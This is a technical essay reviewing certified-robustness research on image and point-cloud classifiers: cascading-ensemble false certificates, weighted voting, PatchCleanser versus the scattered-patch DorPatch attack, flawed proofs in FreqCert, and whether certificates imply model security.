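*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports false certificates in cascading ensembles, which other researchers had used to raise certified accuracy. A cascade passes the input along a chain of models, each with its own valid method of certification. It returns the label and certificate of the first model that can certify its answer. If none can, it returns the last model's label without a certificate.

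A cascade can fail even when every model's certificate is true. Suppose the input is a single number and the attacker can change it by up to 1. Model A outputs "dog" above −0.5 and "cat" below. Model B outputs "cat" below 3 and "dog" above. Each model certifies its label if the input is more than 1 away from the model's boundary.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "dog", not certified | "cat", certified | "cat", certified |
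| 0.8 | "dog", certified | not consulted | "dog", certified |

Model B does output "cat" for every input within 1 of 0, and model A does output "dog" for every input within 1 of 0.8. But moving the input from 0 to 0.8 changes which model is used, and neither certificate covers a change of model.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness. It searches for a nearby input where one model certifies a different label from the one the cascade gave the original input, and no model before it can certify its answer. The last model only has to give a wrong label, because the cascade uses its answer even without a certificate. They ran the attack on published cascades of two to seven image classifiers. Here are four of the 15 tests, with the limit on the change to each pixel value.

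| Test | Best single model, certified accuracy | Cascade, supposed certified accuracy | Supposedly certified inputs that the attack broke | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.67% | 17.15% |

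The attack broke only 2.7% to 17.7% of the supposed certificates on CIFAR-10. Some of the rest may be true, but none of them is proven, because the rule used to issue them is invalid.

In seven tests, all on MNIST, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the best single model's certified accuracy, which proves that the cascade was less robust than that model alone. Mangal and colleagues say this was "almost always" the case, but it was not the case in any of the seven CIFAR-10 tests.

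They also proved that a weighted vote can combine certified models safely. Every model votes, and the ensemble certifies the winning label y only if

V(y, certified) > V(any label, not certified) + V(l, certified) for every l ≠ y

where V is the total weight of the votes of that kind. Within the permitted change, a model that has certified its label can't switch. In the worst case all the others switch to the strongest rival, so their votes count against the winner even if they currently support it. In the cat and dog example, two models with equal weights would get no certificate, because model B's certified vote only equals model A's uncertified one.

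PointCert's proof can rely on an attack leaving most groups unchanged. In this defence, every model receives the altered input, so the proof instead counts the models whose own certificates guarantee that the alteration doesn't change their votes.

The vote can have higher certified accuracy than any of its members. In a thought experiment by Mangal and colleagues, three models are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 inputs, with two of the three succeeding on each of the first 75. The vote's certified accuracy is then 75%. They found such gains hard to achieve on real data, because the models have to succeed on different inputs and still overlap enough to form majorities.

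### Patches in many places at once

PatchCleanser is a certified defence against adversarial patches on images. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, assume that the attacker fully controls the pixels in one square, which can be anywhere in the image. Like a voting defence, PatchCleanser classifies many incomplete versions of the input, but it looks for unanimity instead of a majority:

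1. Hide part of the image behind a mask, try the mask in each of 36 positions, and classify every masked copy. The masks are large enough that at least one of them hides the whole patch.
2. If all the copies receive the same label, return it.
3. Otherwise, take each copy with a minority label and add a second mask in every position. If the label never changes, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

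The certificate applies if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Whatever patch the attacker adds, one of the first masks hides it, and the image with that mask keeps the correct label under every second mask. A wrong minority label fails step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

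*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of a single patch. Its attack spreads changes over the image in squares of 7 by 7 pixels. Changing 3% of a 224 by 224 image allows about 30 such squares, so hiding one region leaves most of them visible. At every step, the attack makes 128 copies of the image, hides random parts of each, and adjusts the squares to fool the classifier on all the copies.

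He et al. tested 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives the accuracy of PatchCleanser when it is set up to defend against a single patch covering up to 3% of the image.

| Pixels changed | LaVAN (one patch) | RP2 (scattered patches) | DorPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 89.1% | 56.4% | 10.2% |
| 6% | 82.8% | 25.8% | 1.2% |
| 12% | 76.2% | 16.7% | 1.0% |

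Scattering the changes was not enough to defeat PatchCleanser. When He and colleagues removed the random hiding from DorPatch's optimisation, the defence's accuracy at 3% rose from 10.2% to 86.7%.

DorPatch also worked on printed photographs of street signs with the squares stuck on by hand. PatchCleanser labelled at most 2.4% of 1,000 video frames correctly, though the test used only two signs. DorPatch needs the classifier's weights but not PatchCleanser's settings. Attacks computed on one undefended network fooled a different one in 45.3% of cases.

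These results are consistent with PatchCleanser's theorem, which covers only one patch that fits behind one mask. They show that a practical attacker isn't restricted to such a patch.

### Certificates for wrong labels

He et al. also report that, with the same settings, PatchCleanser certified a wrong label for 49.8% of the attacked images when DorPatch changed 3% of the pixels, and for 87.1% when it changed 12%.

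Xiang and colleagues certify only labelled test images, because their procedure checks that the prediction under every pair of masks matches the true label. It would reject all of these attacked images. In use, nobody knows the true label, so an operator can only check whether the predictions agree with each other, which is what "certified" means here. If they agree, the theorem correctly guarantees that adding one more patch to the altered image won't change its label, even though that label is wrong.

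An attack that stays within the assumed limit can't turn a correct answer into a certified wrong one. If an altered image is one patch away from the original, the original is also one patch away from it, so a certificate for the altered image guarantees that both receive the same label. If that label is wrong, the defence had already mislabelled the original. Consistent with this, none of the three single-patch attacks that He and colleagues ran on ImageNet produced a certified wrong label.

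The same reasoning applies to PointCert. In the earlier example, 260 groups voted "chair" and 90 voted "sofa". Suppose an attacker adds 200 points and turns 200 votes from "chair" to "sofa", leaving 60 votes for "chair" and 290 for "sofa". PointCert then certifies "sofa" against 114 additions or deletions. The certificate is valid, but it doesn't cover the original cloud, which is 200 deletions away.

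*Certified but Fooled Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates* (2026) studies attacks designed to make a classifier mislabel an altered input and issue a certificate for the wrong label. If the certificate is sound and the original input had a different label, such an attack must move the input farther than the certificate reaches.

### The cost of more masks

One could reply that PatchCleanser extends to several patches by using several masks at once. He et al. calculated how many times the classifier would then have to run for each image, with 36 positions per mask.

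| Separate patches | One round of masking | Two rounds of masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 630 |
| 2 | 630 | about 198,000 |
| 3 | 7,140 | about 25.5 million |

Testing two rounds would have taken too much computation even with two patches, so the experiment used two masks in a single round. Against DorPatch with 3% of the pixels changed, accuracy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. This doesn't show how well the full method would do, because the experiment left out the second round, which rejects wrong labels.

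Two masks could not have provided a guarantee against DorPatch, which can use about 30 separate squares. Using 30 masks instead would require more computing power, and it would also leave the classifier little of the image to look at. For a patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, Xiang and colleagues' formula gives masks 64 pixels wide when there are 36 mask positions, and each mask hides about 8% of the image.

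A defence can avoid the single-patch assumption by counting changed pixels wherever they are, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do, but its guarantee then covers fewer pixels. Their best setting certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against up to 13 changed pixels, about 1.3% of an image. This is less than half the smallest share that DorPatch changed in its tests against PatchCleanser.

### A failed attack and an incomplete proof

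FreqCert, the frequency-based voting defence, certifies against total displacements of up to about 0.12 and kept over 70% accuracy under a PGD attack with a limit of 1.0. In a cloud of 1,024 points, these limits let an attacker move every point by about 0.004 and 0.03 respectively.

Zhou and colleagues describe a standard PGD attack with a limit on total displacement. They don't mention adapting it to the vote, such as by averaging the loss over the groups, or any way to get a gradient through the step that forms the groups. The 70% is therefore weak evidence of robustness at 1.0. It is not evidence that the proof is correct, because the experiment would probably not have contradicted a made-up certificate of 0.5 for the same clouds either.

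FreqCert forms its groups by first linking each point to its nearest neighbours and computing the frequency patterns of the resulting graph. These patterns range from smooth to rapid variation across the object. A point's dominant frequency is the frequency of the pattern that is strongest there. FreqCert then draws 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, each favouring points whose dominant frequencies fall in a different band.

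The first theorem gives a radius within which no group is supposed to change its vote. In the extended version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues argue that displacements smaller than this radius leave every point's dominant frequency unchanged, so each group keeps the same members, and they conclude that the prediction is stable. But the proof does not bound how much the base classifier's output can change when the points inside a group move.

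PointCert doesn't need such a bound, because an unaffected group contains the same points at the same coordinates. In FreqCert, an attacker can move every point slightly, so all 32 groups can be new inputs even if their membership stays the same. If a base classifier outputs "chair" for the original 32 groups and "sofa" for anything else, moving every point even slightly would change every vote. Zhou and colleagues make no assumption that excludes such a classifier, so the theorem is false as stated.

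The proofs have further problems:

- **The frequency patterns.** Moving points changes the network of neighbours and therefore the patterns, but the proof treats them as fixed. It therefore doesn't establish that the groups keep their members.
- **A false inequality.** One step uses 2x + x² < x/2 for small positive x. The left side is always more than four times the right side.
- **A misplaced factor.** The second theorem allows some groups to change. Its proof moves √K, where K is the number of frequencies, from the bottom of a fraction to the top. With K = 128, the resulting radius is 64 times what the proof's own threshold for each point supports. If the experiments used this factor, the largest certificate would shrink from 0.12 to about 0.002.
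- **The vote margin.** The second theorem lets up to 15 of the 32 votes change, whatever the original count. That is safe if the vote was unanimous, but if it was 17 to 15, two changed votes are enough to reverse it.

A repair would need to certify each group's vote against small movements of its points. The rule that Mangal and colleagues proved could then combine the certified votes. The repair would also need a proof that the groups keep the same members, or a limit on how many groups can change.

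Real networks probably rarely change their votes at a displacement of 0.12, since PGD left most labels intact at eight times that distance, and these problems don't show otherwise. But without a valid proof, FreqCert's certified accuracy is not a guaranteed lower bound on its worst-case accuracy, and its reported lead over randomised smoothing comes from comparing an unproved figure with a proved one.

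### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certification does not yet guarantee security. They worry that current certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security", because people who deploy a certified model may see no need for other protection.

Their main argument is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, without showing that the current label is right. Attacked and clean inputs can both have certificates, so a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the input. In their example, a classifier that gives every input the same label can certify all of them and still be useless.

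This is true for a single input in use, but certified accuracy also depends on correctness, so the useless classifier would score very low. PatchCleanser's 62.1% includes only images that the defence labels correctly, and is an estimate of how often it will be both right and protected on similar images.

A certificate is also more informative about a single input than Cullen and colleagues suggest. If the attacker stayed within the certified size, the clean input would have received the same label, so the attack did not cause any error in it. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label would be the same, but object that it can still be wrong. Such errors are a matter of ordinary accuracy, which robustness certificates are not meant to guarantee.

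They also argue that certificates help attackers by showing where not to search, and recommend that only people with trusted access should see them. Seeing certificates could help an attacker who otherwise sees only a model's outputs. An attacker with full access to PointCert can count the votes and calculate the certificate anyway, and the guarantee already allows for that. The certificate can only help with attacks beyond the certified size, where evaluators could also use it to build stronger tests.

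Cullen and colleagues' objection to narrow assumptions is harder to answer, and DorPatch illustrates it well. They point out that the usual limits on the size of a change are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of the whole input. A slight rotation moves nearly every point, so PointCert's certificate doesn't apply, even though the object looks the same.

An attacker of a deployed system does not have to stay within the certified size. For example, someone who places an object in front of a scanner could add more than 200 points, the most that PointCert can certify.
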